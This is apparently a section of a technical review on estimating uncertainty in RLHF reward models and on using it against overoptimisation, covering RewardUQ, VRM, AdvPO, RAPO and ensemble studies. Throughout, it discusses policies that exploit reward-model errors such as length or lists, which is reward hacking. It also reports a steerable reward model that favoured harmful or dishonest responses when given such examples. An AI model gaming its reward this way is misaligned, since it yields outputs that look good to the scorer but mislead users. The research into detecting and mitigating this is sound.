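A developer can give a distribution to a few thousand weights or to billions. The reward model in the table has 7 billion weights, and its final layer takes as input an embedding of 4,096 numbers, which is the network's internal summary of the prompt and response.

| Location of the uncertainty | What stays fixed | Uncertain weights | Computation per response |
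|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | Everything below it | 4,096 | One run of the network and a formula |
| 20 separate heads | Everything below the heads | About 540,000 per head | One run and 20 small networks |
| LoRA matrices | The pretrained weights | About 6 million at rank 8 | One run per weight sample |
| All weights | Nothing | 7 billion | One run per weight sample |

The last layer takes the least computation and allows the most accurate posterior. A full covariance matrix for 4,096 weights has 16.8 million entries, which is small enough to compute, so there is no need for a diagonal Gaussian. For the difference between two responses, the variance is

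(z_A − z_B)ᵀ Σ (z_A − z_B),

where z_A and z_B are the embeddings and Σ is the covariance matrix. The formula needs no weight samples, and shared offsets cancel in it. However, it treats the embedding as correct. If the network gives a repetitive answer almost the same embedding as a good one, the two receive almost the same score under every setting of the last layer, and the variance of their difference is close to zero.

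Separate heads are small networks that each compute a score from the same embedding. Their scores can differ in more complicated ways than a linear layer allows, but they depend on the embedding just as much. The differences come from different random initializations, so they need not match the spread of any posterior.

Uncertainty in the LoRA matrices affects the embedding itself, because different weight samples process the text differently. LoRA also suits IVON's prior, which is centred on zero. Setting the LoRA weights to zero gives the original pretrained model, so the prior favours small changes to it.

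Training all the weights with IVON would cover the most uncertainty, but IVON's three numbers per weight would take 84 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and the weight sample could take another 28. The usual prior would also pull the pretrained weights towards zero and gradually erase what they encode, though a developer could avoid this by centring the prior on the pretrained values. Making more weights uncertain also doesn't guarantee better uncertainty estimates, since in linear models the excess variance of a diagonal Gaussian on familiar inputs can grow with the number of weights.

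### The RewardUQ comparison

Researchers at ETH Zurich released *RewardUQ* in February 2026 to compare these choices under the same conditions. They tested four methods, all trained with AdamW. None of the methods used IVON or otherwise learned a variational distribution over weights.

- The MLP-head ensemble has 20 heads on a fixed language model. Each head is a small network with two layers of 128 units.
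- The LoRA ensemble has eight rank-16 adapters, each with its own linear head.
- The Bayesian linear head applies a Laplace approximation to a single linear layer on a fixed language model.
- The dropout method has no separate reward head. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on the comparisons and treats the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model as its reward. Twenty random dropout patterns just before the output layer give 20 rewards.

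Each method started from either Qwen3, a family of general language models, or Skywork-Reward-V2, versions of Qwen3 already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The Qwen3 models had 0.6 to 32 billion weights and the Skywork models 0.6 to 8 billion, but the LoRA ensemble and the dropout method were used only on models of up to 4 billion because of the compute they required. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork set (77,000) and a set from the Tulu 3 project (273,000). The test set was RewardBench.

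#### Confident and unconfident predictions

A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. A useful uncertainty estimate gives a high confident-true rate and a low confident-false rate.

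Shared offsets also affect these rates because the intervals are separate. In the example with scores of 1 to 4 and 0.5 to 3.5, the prediction counts as unconfident although every sample prefers A. The training penalty should limit this effect in the two ensembles. The Bayesian linear head has no such penalty and computes a separate variance for each response.

The interval widths are also partly a choice. *RewardUQ* multiplies the standard deviation by 2 for the MLP-head ensemble and the dropout method, and by 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. To save computation, it also omits the factor p(1 − p) from the linear head's curvature. This factor is at most a quarter, so the curvature from the data becomes at least four times too large. In directions that the data constrain well, the standard deviation is then at most half its proper size. The confident rates therefore show how well each method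 works with its chosen interval width, which may differ from the width its posterior implies.

To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* combines the rates into one score:

CT / (T + 0.2 F) − CF / (F + 0.2 T).

T and F are the shares of predictions that are true and false, and CT and CF are the shares that are confident and true, and confident and false. Suppose a model is right on 80% of comparisons and is confident in half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones. CT is then 0.40, CF is 0.04, and the model's ranking score is 0.476 − 0.111 = 0.365. If the same model reported no uncertainty, every prediction would count as confident, and the score would rise to 0.952 − 0.556 = 0.397. The ranking can therefore favour a model that reports no uncertainty over one that flags four fifths of its errors as uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that the score involves trade-offs and may not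 capture everything that matters in later use.

#### Calibration of the bounds

*RewardUQ* also tests whether the bounds on the preference probability hold. It sorts the lower bounds into bins and computes the expected bound calibration error,

EBCE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × max(average lower bound − observed frequency, 0).

If the lower bounds in a bin average 0.70 and raters chose that response only 65% of the time, the bin adds 0.05 times its share of the comparisons to the error. The upper bounds give the same total, because each comparison appears in both orders. The error counts only violated bounds, so bounds of 0 and 1 on every comparison would give an error of zero. A low EBCE is therefore informative only if the model is also confident on many comparisons.

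During tuning, the researchers kept only settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 and an EBCE of at most 0.01 on held-out UltraFeedback data, then chose the one with the best ranking score. These limits exclude some models with intervals that are too narrow, but they don't exclude a well-calibrated model that reports no uncertainty.

#### Results

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the MLP-head ensemble beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The model's size and starting point mattered most.

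Starting from plain Qwen3, the two methods with a fixed language model did worse than the LoRA ensemble and the dropout method, both of which can change how the network represents a response. Starting from a Skywork reward model helped the fixed-model methods a great deal, raising both accuracy and the confident-true rate, especially for the Bayesian linear head. Most earlier studies started from general language models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that they would probably have done better with a model already tuned for rewards.

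This advantage may come largely from the 26 million comparisons used to train the Skywork models, about a hundred times as many as in the study's largest training set. The reported uncertainty covers only the later training on the smaller sets. Any error the model learned from the earlier comparisons is part of the fixed embedding, which the last-layer methods treat as certain.

Larger models were generally more accurate, but the gains in ranking score shrank as size increased. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, since the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. Small models put most of their probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident in the few cases they were more certain about.

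Calibration differed little between the methods. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-weight Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback, EBCE was below 0.01 with every method. Across all the experiments, it typically stayed below 0.04. The clearest exception was the MLP-head ensemble on the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model, where EBCE rose sharply, possibly because of overfitting.

These results suggest that a developer considering IVON should first choose a good starting model. A Laplace approximation on the last layer is also a demanding baseline, because it needs only one run of the network per response and often had the best ranking score. IVON on the LoRA matrices would have to do clearly better to justify 16 or more runs. A fair comparison would use the same starting model and compute every uncertainty from score differences.

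### Variational models with hidden variables

Several recent reward models use variational inference to learn a distribution over a hidden quantity assumed to lie behind each judgement, such as a user's taste, instead of over the model's weights. The training objective again combines an expected loss with a KL divergence from a prior, but an encoder network with a single setting of its weights computes the distribution from the input.

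A posterior over weights is wide where the training data constrain the weights poorly, whereas an encoder's variance is another output of a network and can be as wrong as the score on an unfamiliar response. A developer could combine the two approaches by training the encoder with IVON.

#### Hidden features of the prompt and response

*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models how a rater might reach a judgement. The model uses the prompt to infer a distribution over the importance of several objectives, such as honesty and helpfulness, and uses the prompt and response together to infer a Gaussian over features such as coherence. A final network turns samples of both into a reward. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 89.0% with an ordinary reward model to 92.4%.

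They also trained policies against both reward models and compared the policies' answers with those of a GPT-4 model, adjusting for length. The win rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8% with the ordinary reward model to 50.4% with VRM, but the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 55.3% to 52.0%. These experiments measure accuracy and win rates, so they don't show whether the hidden variables give useful uncertainty estimates.

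#### Hidden preferences in a context

An ordinary reward model applies the same standard to every prompt after training. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) introduces a model that lets the user change the standard by adding example comparisons to the input. The model gives each response a utility and a confidence, and uses them to form a Beta distribution over the probability that one response beats the other. The utilities determine the mean of this distribution through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the confidences determine how concentrated it is around that mean.

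With one example in the input, the model was right on 60.5% of the comparisons in RM-Bench, a test set for reward models. With 64 examples it was right on 70.8%, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The main benefit is that the examples can change which responses the model favours. When they favoured the more harmful or dishonest response, the model did too in up to 89% of cases.

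The confidence is a poor guide to whether a response is familiar. If κ is the weight on the KL term and the prior is uniform, Hong and colleagues prove that the loss on a single comparison is lowest at a concentration of

2 + 1/κ.

They set κ to 0.1 divided by the number of examples, so the best concentration is 12 with one example and 162 with 16. The formula doesn't depend on the text of the responses or the amount of similar training data. Disagreement between raters about the pair doesn't change the best concentration either, because it moves only the mean. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would therefore output the same concentration for every pair with the same number of examples.

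#### Hidden preferences of a user

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) learn several reward functions shared by all users, each for a different style of preference. An encoder infers a Gaussian over a user's preferences from their past choices and converts it into a weight for each style, with the weights adding up to 1.

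The method computes its variance from score differences, so shared offsets cancel. If d_k is the lead of response A over response B under style k, and u_k is the user's weight on that style, then

mean lead = Σ u_k d_k,

variance = Σ u_k (d_k − mean lead)².

The model shrinks the mean lead before converting it to a probability:

p = sigmoid(mean lead / √(1 + π × variance / 8)).

Suppose a user gives equal weight to two styles, and A's lead is 3 under one and −1 under the other. The mean lead is 1 and the variance is 4, so p is 0.65 instead of 0.73. If A led by 1 under both styles, the variance would be zero and p would remain 0.73.

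On PRISM, a dataset of conversations with ratings from many individual users, the ECE fell from 0.084 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to 0.027. But on a set of summaries with 150 training comparisons per user, the ECE rose slightly, from 0.116 to 0.122.

The variance measures disagreement between styles of preference, not the epistemic uncertainty that a posterior over weights is meant to measure. It may stay large for a user who values both brevity and detail, even after thousands of choices, and it may be almost zero for a response that exploits an error common to all the shared reward functions.

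#### Hidden factors and an uncertain last layer

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a variational posterior over weights. For each response, its model infers the strength of many hidden factors. The reward is the sum of each factor's strength times a weight that all responses share. The strengths and shared weights must be non-negative, and both have learned distributions. The shared weights form the last layer, so the variational posterior over weights covers only that layer, while the language model beneath it has one setting of its weights.

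The priors favour values near zero, so the model should rely on few factors and give little weight to accidental ones such as length. With a Gemma model of about 2 billion weights and 40,000 training comparisons, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 68.8% to 74.2%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

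The lower correlation directly improves the reward, because it removes part of an error that a policy could exploit. It is only weak evidence about the posterior's variances, because the priors can suppress the length factor through the average values of the shared weights even if the spread around those averages is wrong. Duan and colleagues also trained policies against a larger reward model of this kind. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of answers, two human experts preferred the trained policy's answer in 51% of judgements and the original model's in 31%, with ties in the rest. The comparison supports the reward model as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of the uncertain last layer.

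## Using reward uncertainty to select responses, train policies and choose labels

Each weight sample of the reward model gives a response its own score, but best-of-n selection and policy training need a single reward per response. A developer can average the scores or lower the reward for responses whose scores vary widely. This variation also helps the developer decide which comparisons to send to raters.

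### Rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three rules for combining the scores of several reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The rules work in the same way for weight samples:

- The mean rule uses the average score.
- The worst-case rule uses the lowest score.
- The variance penalty uses the mean minus k times the variance, where the developer chooses k.

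The last two rules depend on the spread of a response's scores, which includes any offset shared by all responses to a prompt. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much of the spread is shared. They trained ten linear heads on one fixed language model and scored RewardBench responses on a scale of 1 to 20. On reasoning questions, the variance of the better response's score across the heads averaged 4.71, but the variance of the difference between the better and worse responses' scores averaged 0.09. On chat questions, they averaged 4.22 and 2.37.

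A developer can remove the offset by subtracting the score of a fixed reference response within each weight sample. Subtracting the candidates' average score also works when there are many candidates, but with only two it gives both the same variance, so a variance penalty can never change the choice between them.

Suppose, relative to such a reference, response A has a mean reward of 2.0 and a variance of 0.02, while response B has a mean of 2.6 and a variance of 0.5. The table shows their rewards under each rule if the scores are Gaussian. The last column assumes B's posterior variance is a hundredth of the correct value.

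| Rule | A | B | B, variance understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Worst of 5 samples, on average | 1.84 | 1.78 | 2.52 |
| Worst of 64 samples, on average | 1.67 | 0.94 | 2.43 |
| Variance penalty, k = 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.55 | 2.60 |
| Variance penalty, k = 5 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 2.575 |

With the correct variance, the mean and the weak penalty favour B and the other rules favour A, but every rule favours B when the variance is understated. A diagonal Gaussian can understate the variance by this much, as it did in the two-weight example on the input (1, −1).

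The worst-case rule becomes stricter as the developer draws more samples. The variance penalty doesn't, but its strength depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so a value of k that suits one reward model may not suit another.

### Deriving a pessimistic reward

Hahami and colleagues derive a single formula that connects the three rules. Their paper is theoretical and contains no experiments with reward models.

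Imagine an adversary who can replace the distribution p of a response's reward with a worse distribution Q, at a cost of τ · KL(Q ‖ p). The pessimistic reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

min over Q of E_Q[r] + τ · KL(Q ‖ p).

Let Z = E_p[exp(−r/τ)], and let Q* be the distribution p(r) exp(−r/τ) / Z, which moves probability towards low rewards. Substituting Q* into the KL divergence gives

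E_Q[r] + τ · KL(Q ‖ p) = τ · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − τ log Z.

The last term doesn't depend on Q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the adversary does best by choosing Q*. The pessimistic reward is therefore

−τ log E_p[exp(−r/τ)].

For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation equals exp(−μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)), and the pessimistic reward becomes

μ − σ²/(2τ).

At τ = 0.1, A scores 2.0 − 0.02/0.2 = 1.9 and B scores 2.6 − 0.5/0.2 = 0.1. If the posterior instead gives B a variance of 0.005, B scores 2.575, which is higher than A.

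Policy training magnifies these differences, because the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/τ). With the mean rewards, B's probability rises relative to A's by a factor of about 400. With the pessimistic rewards, A's rises relative to B's by a factor of about 66 million. With the understated variance, B's again rises relative to A's, by a factor of about 850.

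The three rules correspond to different values of τ or assumptions about p. When τ is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from making any changes, and the formula gives the mean. As τ approaches zero, the penalty disappears, and the formula gives the lowest sampled reward. When p is Gaussian, the formula gives the variance penalty with k = 1/(2τ). For other distributions, the variance penalty keeps only the first two terms of a series, and the next term depends on the distribution's skewness.

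Leaving out the later terms can matter a great deal. Suppose eight of ten samples give a response a score of 3 and the other two give it a score of 1:

| τ | Exact formula | Gaussian form |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.57 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | −0.96 |

At τ = 0.1, the Gaussian form gives a reward well below the lowest score from any sample.

The Gaussian form can also rank two responses in the wrong order when every weight sample ranks them the same way. Suppose four weight samples score one response at 1, 3, 5 and 7, and another at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Every sample scores the first response higher, but the variance of its scores is four times as large. At τ = 0.5, the Gaussian form gives the first response −2.67 and the second −0.17. The exact formula gives 1.68 and 0.62, and it always preserves the order when all the samples rank two responses the same way.

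#### Choosing how pessimistic to be

The KL coefficient restrains the policy, while the adversary's penalty coefficient controls how much uncertainty lowers the reward. Hahami and colleagues use the same τ for both for simplicity, but note that the two need not be equal. In the example, A beats B only if the adversary's coefficient is below 0.4. A developer could reasonably choose a value above or below 0.4, whatever the KL coefficient is.

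A posterior doesn't by itself imply pessimism either. Hahami and colleagues also treat policy training as a form of Bayesian inference and average over the uncertain reward. This gives an effective reward of τ log E_p[exp(r/τ)], or μ + σ²/(2τ) for a Gaussian, which rises with uncertainty. At τ = 0.1, A would get 2.1 and B would get 5.1. The pessimistic version is a deliberate precaution against errors that a policy might exploit.

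### What more weight samples can correct

A variance estimated from a few weight samples is rough, with a relative standard error of about 71% for 5 samples and 18% for 64. At τ = 0.1, these errors change B's pessimistic reward by about 1.8 and 0.4 points. Even if everything else were exact, underestimating B's variance would rank B above A about one time in nine with 5 samples and almost never with 64.

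Drawing 64 samples from one IVON posterior takes far less computation than training 64 reward models, but more samples reduce only the error in estimating the posterior's variance. If B's variance should be 0.5 but the posterior's value is 0.005, 64 samples will give an estimate close to 0.005, and B will win every time.

The exact formula needs far more samples than the Gaussian form. With 5 samples, it would give B about 1.9 on average instead of 0.1, because so few samples rarely include the very low rewards that dominate the expectation. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the Gaussian form when there are few samples.

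The Gaussian form avoids this problem by assuming that the distribution is Gaussian far into its tail. For B at τ = 0.1, the adversary's distribution Q* is centred on −2.4, seven standard deviations below B's mean. No practical number of weight samples could show whether the posterior is still Gaussian there, so the large penalty on B depends partly on that assumption.

### Best-of-n selection

Coste and colleagues tested their rules on ensembles of 3 to 10 reward models and used a larger gold model's scores as the measure of true quality. Both pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation. According to Hahami and colleagues, later work by Eisenstein and others found that the worst-case rule can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar. Members can also share errors, which no rule for combining their scores can remove.

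Yang and colleagues applied the same approach to a reward model with a posterior over its LoRA weights. They used a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion weights to generate pairs of responses, and a LLaMA reward model with 7 billion weights to label the better response in each pair. The LLaMA model had been trained on human comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions and responses. They then trained a proxy reward model with 70 million weights on the LLaMA model's labels and applied Laplace-LoRA to it.

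For the test, the language model wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Yang and colleagues didn't need to draw a new set of responses for each value of n. If one sorts all N responses by proxy score, the response in position i from the bottom wins a random group of n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected result of best-of-n selection. With four responses and n = 2, for example, the top response wins half of the possible pairs.

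The gold score of the ordinary reward model eventually fell as n grew. Subtracting a multiple of either the variance or the standard deviation from the reward gave higher gold scores at large n. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance may have done slightly better at smaller n. Yang and colleagues plot these results without a table of scores, so the size of the improvement is hard to state precisely.

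An ensemble of ordinary reward models also did much better than a single one, and adding Laplace-LoRA to every member improved it further. For the combined method, Yang and colleagues divided the sum of the members' variances by the square of the number of members, which assumes that the members' errors are independent. Five members with a variance of 0.5 each then have a combined variance of 0.1, whether or not their mean scores agree. Treating the ensemble as a mixture of posteriors would instead give a variance of 0.5 plus the variance of the members' mean scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a penalty on the mixture variance would work.

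The same gold model supplied the training labels and judged the results. So the experiment can show whether uncertainty helps when a small reward model fails to copy a larger one, but not whether uncertainty identifies the gold model's own mistakes about human preferences.

### Considering the worst case for the whole policy

Penalizing each response separately can be too cautious. Suppose it is unclear whether raters like long answers, and a reward model's weight on length could be wrong by 1 in either direction. A policy writes long answers (length feature +1) half the time and short ones (−1) the other half. Taking the worst case for each response separately lowers every reward by 1, which assumes that raters dislike both long and short answers. Under any single value of the weight, the gains on one kind of answer cancel the losses on the other, so the policy's average reward doesn't change.

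Adversarial Policy Optimization, or AdvPO, applies this idea to policy training. Zhang and colleagues keep the reward model's embeddings fixed and consider all final-layer weights within a confidence region around the trained ones. The adversary must choose one set of weights for the whole policy. The method also subtracts the reward of reference responses, such as good human-written answers, computed with the same weights. If g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the references, the adversary can lower the policy's relative reward by

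b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g).

Here b sets the size of the confidence region, and M is large in directions that the embeddings of the training responses cover well. The penalty grows when the policy moves away from the references in a direction with little training data. The rewards are relative to the references, so a constant offset cancels. But the penalty depends only on average embeddings, so large departures in opposite directions can also cancel, even if both produce bad responses.

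Zhang and colleagues first used a LLaMA gold model with 13 billion weights as the judge, and a policy and a proxy reward model with 7 billion weights each. They trained the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Final-layer uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. Disagreement among three reward models with 3 billion weights each tracked the gap less well, particularly on summaries, and using five models didn't fix this. The gold score stayed high with AdvPO after it had begun to fall with PPO.

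They then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the policies' answers in pairs. GPT-4 showed a strong bias towards answers in certain positions, so they combined its judgements with human labels:

| Comparison | Dialogue: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response vs PPO | 33.5% / 27.0% | 50% / 30% |
| AdvPO vs PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
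| AdvPO vs PPO with references | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| AdvPO vs penalty on each response | 36.0% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| AdvPO vs AdvPO without references | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

The method in the first row uses the same final-layer uncertainty estimate as AdvPO, so the estimate was useful even with a simple penalty. On summaries, much of AdvPO's advantage seems to come from the references. It led PPO by 57 points, but led a version of PPO that also used references by only 16. That remaining lead is evidence for the worst-case method itself. The references were less helpful on dialogues, where their quality varied more.

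### Variance-aware policy training

Uncertainty can also change how strongly training pulls a policy back towards its reference model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained policies to maximise

reward − variance × log(π / π_ref),

so that moving towards a response costs more if its reward is uncertain. They measured risk, the probability that a trained policy is worse than its reference model.

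They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO for each of seven combinations of language model and reward model. When GPT-2 learned from an ensemble of ten reward models, with a larger Llama reward model as the judge, the risk fell from 29% to 5%. In the other six combinations, Qwen2.5-0.5B or Mistral-7B learned from a Gemini or DeepSeek model's rewards, and the risk fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. The average true reward was statistically indistinguishable between the methods in every combination, but the variance of the true reward across policies was 2.5 to 9 times lower with the new method.

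The GPT-2 result is stronger evidence because its judge was separate from the reward models. In the other experiments, Gemini or DeepSeek gave each text an interval of scores, which was wider if people would disagree about the text, so the interval described mainly aleatoric uncertainty. The training reward was a random number from this interval and the "true" reward was its midpoint, so the errors averaged zero by design. An interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the KL penalty 33 times as strong as in ordinary PPO. Some of the reduction in spread could therefore come from policies staying closer to their starting point.

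With a scoring range of 1–10 instead of 1–100, the variances of different responses were more alike. The new method's advantage shrank, and the ratio between the two methods' reward variances fell from 4.5 to 1.8.

#### Dividing by the variance

The 2024 paper by Banerjee and colleagues, which they have since revised, develops this approach further in a method called RAPO (Risk-Aware Policy Optimization). It replaces each reward with

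(reward − baseline) / variance,

where the baseline is an average of the rewards to the same prompt, weighted by one over their variances. If reward errors are Gaussian with known covariances, and the policy makes only small changes, they prove that a limit on policy changes weighted by those covariances gives the lowest risk among a broad class of limits. RAPO is a practical approximation that keeps PPO's usual KL penalty.

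Dividing by the variance has a different effect from subtracting it. Add a third response C to the example, with a mean of 2.3 and a variance of 0.02:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Reward minus the plain average | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| RAPO score | −7.9 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| RAPO score, B's variance understated | −22.5 | 30 | −7.5 |

RAPO moves the policy mainly towards C, which is a reliable improvement over A. It still gives B a slightly positive score, although the pessimistic reward puts B far below A. Understating the variance is at least as harmful here as with a penalty, because it makes B the main target of training instead of a minor influence.

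For the main experiments, Banerjee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on a shared Llama-3.2-1B model with about 9,700 human comparisons from AlpacaFarm. Each policy used one head for its rewards and the other 19 to estimate the variance. AlpacaFarm's human-preference reward model served as the judge. They also tested a variance penalty with k = 0.1, which they describe as the best setting in the work of Coste and colleagues. The table gives the risk at several limits on the KL divergence from the reference model:

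| Policy and method | KL up to 0.5 | KL up to 2 | KL up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, PPO | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, variance penalty | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, RAPO | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, variance penalty | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

RAPO greatly reduced the risk for Qwen, while the variance penalty hardly differed from ordinary PPO. But k = 0.1 is a weak penalty. In the formula of Hahami and colleagues, it corresponds to an adversary's coefficient of τ = 5, whereas τ = 0.1 would give k = 5. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about stronger variance penalties.

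In their simulations of a choice among 100 responses, a stronger penalty increased the risk, which was 19% without any use of uncertainty, 20% with k = 0.1 and 33% with k = 1. The simulated errors average zero for every response, so a high variance doesn't mean that a response is overrated, and subtracting the variance discourages good and bad responses alike. This changes when a developer picks the highest of many scores, because selection favours responses with large positive errors.

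Several features of the Qwen experiment call for caution:

- The heads chose the right response in only 58.6% of held-out comparisons, so ordinary PPO had a particularly poor reward to learn from.
- The risk counts a tiny improvement over the reference model as a success, so a low risk doesn't imply a large gain in quality.
- PPO drew only one response per prompt, so RAPO used one baseline for a whole batch of prompts and didn't remove offsets that differ between prompts.
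- Banerjee and colleagues give two counts of the runs behind each Qwen figure, 20 and 60 to 69, though RAPO's advantage is large under either.

They also tested how many models the variance estimate needs. In a simulation where ignoring uncertainty gave a risk of 3.4%, using the exact variances reduced it to 0.8%. Estimates from 20 models gave 1.0% and estimates from 5 gave 2.3%, but estimates from 3 raised it to 5.2%. IVON would help reduce the error from using too few models, because sampling weights from it takes little compute. But the simulated models were all drawn from the correct distribution, so the test doesn't cover a posterior with the wrong variances.

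### Choosing which comparisons to label

A developer who can afford more labels should look for uncertain comparisons instead of avoiding them, an approach called active preference learning. The developer should choose comparisons with high epistemic uncertainty, measured as the variance of the preference probability across weight samples, because more labels would not reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

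Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, tested a way to choose which responses to compare, using a Laplace approximation on the final layer of a reward model. For each prompt, the policy generates several responses. The method draws a set of final-layer weights from the posterior and picks the response that scores highest under that draw. It then picks a rival using two criteria. One favours other strong responses, and the other favours the response that makes the preference probability most uncertain. A setting α between 0 and 1 mixes the two, from only uncertainty at α = 0 to only strength at α = 1.

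Cercola and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million weights for both the policy and the reward model. PairRM, an existing reward model, took the place of human raters. The baseline labelled random pairs of the policy's responses. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was as follows:

| Choice of comparisons | 1,400 labels, average of three runs | 3,500 labels, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |
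| Uncertain rivals (α = 0) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Strong rivals (α = 1) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Choosing the pairs improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points with 1,400 labels, but using uncertainty to choose the second response in each pair made little difference. With 3,500 labels, the best result came from ignoring uncertainty at this step, although the posterior still influenced the choice of the first response. Much of the gain may therefore come from comparing strong responses with each other. The baseline became less accurate with more labels, which suggests that a single run is too noisy to rank the settings. Cercola and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy, so the effect on a trained policy, or on a large reward model with human raters, is unknown.

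Active labelling only needs the uncertainties to be ranked correctly, so multiplying all the variances by a constant does no harm. Ranking errors, however, can waste labels. In the two-weight example, the diagonal Gaussian gives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same variance, so it gives no reason to label one rather than the other. Under the exact posterior, one more label at (1, 1) would leave the variance there at about 0.010, while a label at (1, −1) would reduce the variance there from 2.0 to 0.67. A developer who relied on the diagonal Gaussian could keep paying for labels on familiar comparisons while the reward model stayed uncertain about the responses that a policy might exploit.

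## What even an exact weight posterior would miss

A posterior over weights measures disagreement among the weight settings that fit the comparisons under the assumed model. If nearly all of those settings make the same error, their scores agree, so the variance is small even though the scores are wrong. Estimating curvature better, modelling correlations between weights and choosing the temperature well would not reveal the error, because the exact posterior contains it too.

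Suppose raters consistently favour longer answers, even when the extra length adds nothing. Their choices imply a weight of 0.5 on length, although the right weight is 0. The responses in each comparison differ in length by one unit, p(1 − p) averages 0.2 and the prior variance is 1. A policy then finds a response 6 units longer than its rivals:

| Comparisons | Points by which the response is overrated | Variance from the length weight | Pessimistic deduction at τ = 0.1 |
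|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 3.0 | 0.0018 | 0.009 |

More comparisons from the same raters remove the deduction for uncertainty but don't correct the reward model's error. The posterior correctly shows little doubt about what these raters choose, but their choices are a biased measure of quality.

### Errors that separately trained reward models share

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how often reward models make the same errors. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, again with different seeds.

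The 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on familiar comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models with different pretraining disagreed about the best of 16 new responses more than half the time.

Variety in pretraining made ensembles more useful. With the largest reward models, best-of-n selection produced summaries that beat those of the starting policy at these rates:

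| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models that differ only in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five models that differ in pretraining | 90% |

Eisenstein and colleagues scored these results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons. They also scored the trained policies with PaLM-2, a general language model that was not trained on those comparisons, and found more overoptimisation. A gold model trained on the same data as the proxy can therefore share the proxy's errors and make a policy look better than it is.

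Even the ensembles with varied pretraining let several errors through:

- In dialogues, about half of the trained policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the training comparisons.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

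These errors seem to have different causes. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly amplified that preference. But the comparisons showed no overall preference for lists, which were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that policies move into regions far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

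An IVON posterior comes from one pretrained model and one fine-tuning run, so its weight samples are probably no more likely than the members of a fine-tuning ensemble to differ in how they score lists or length.

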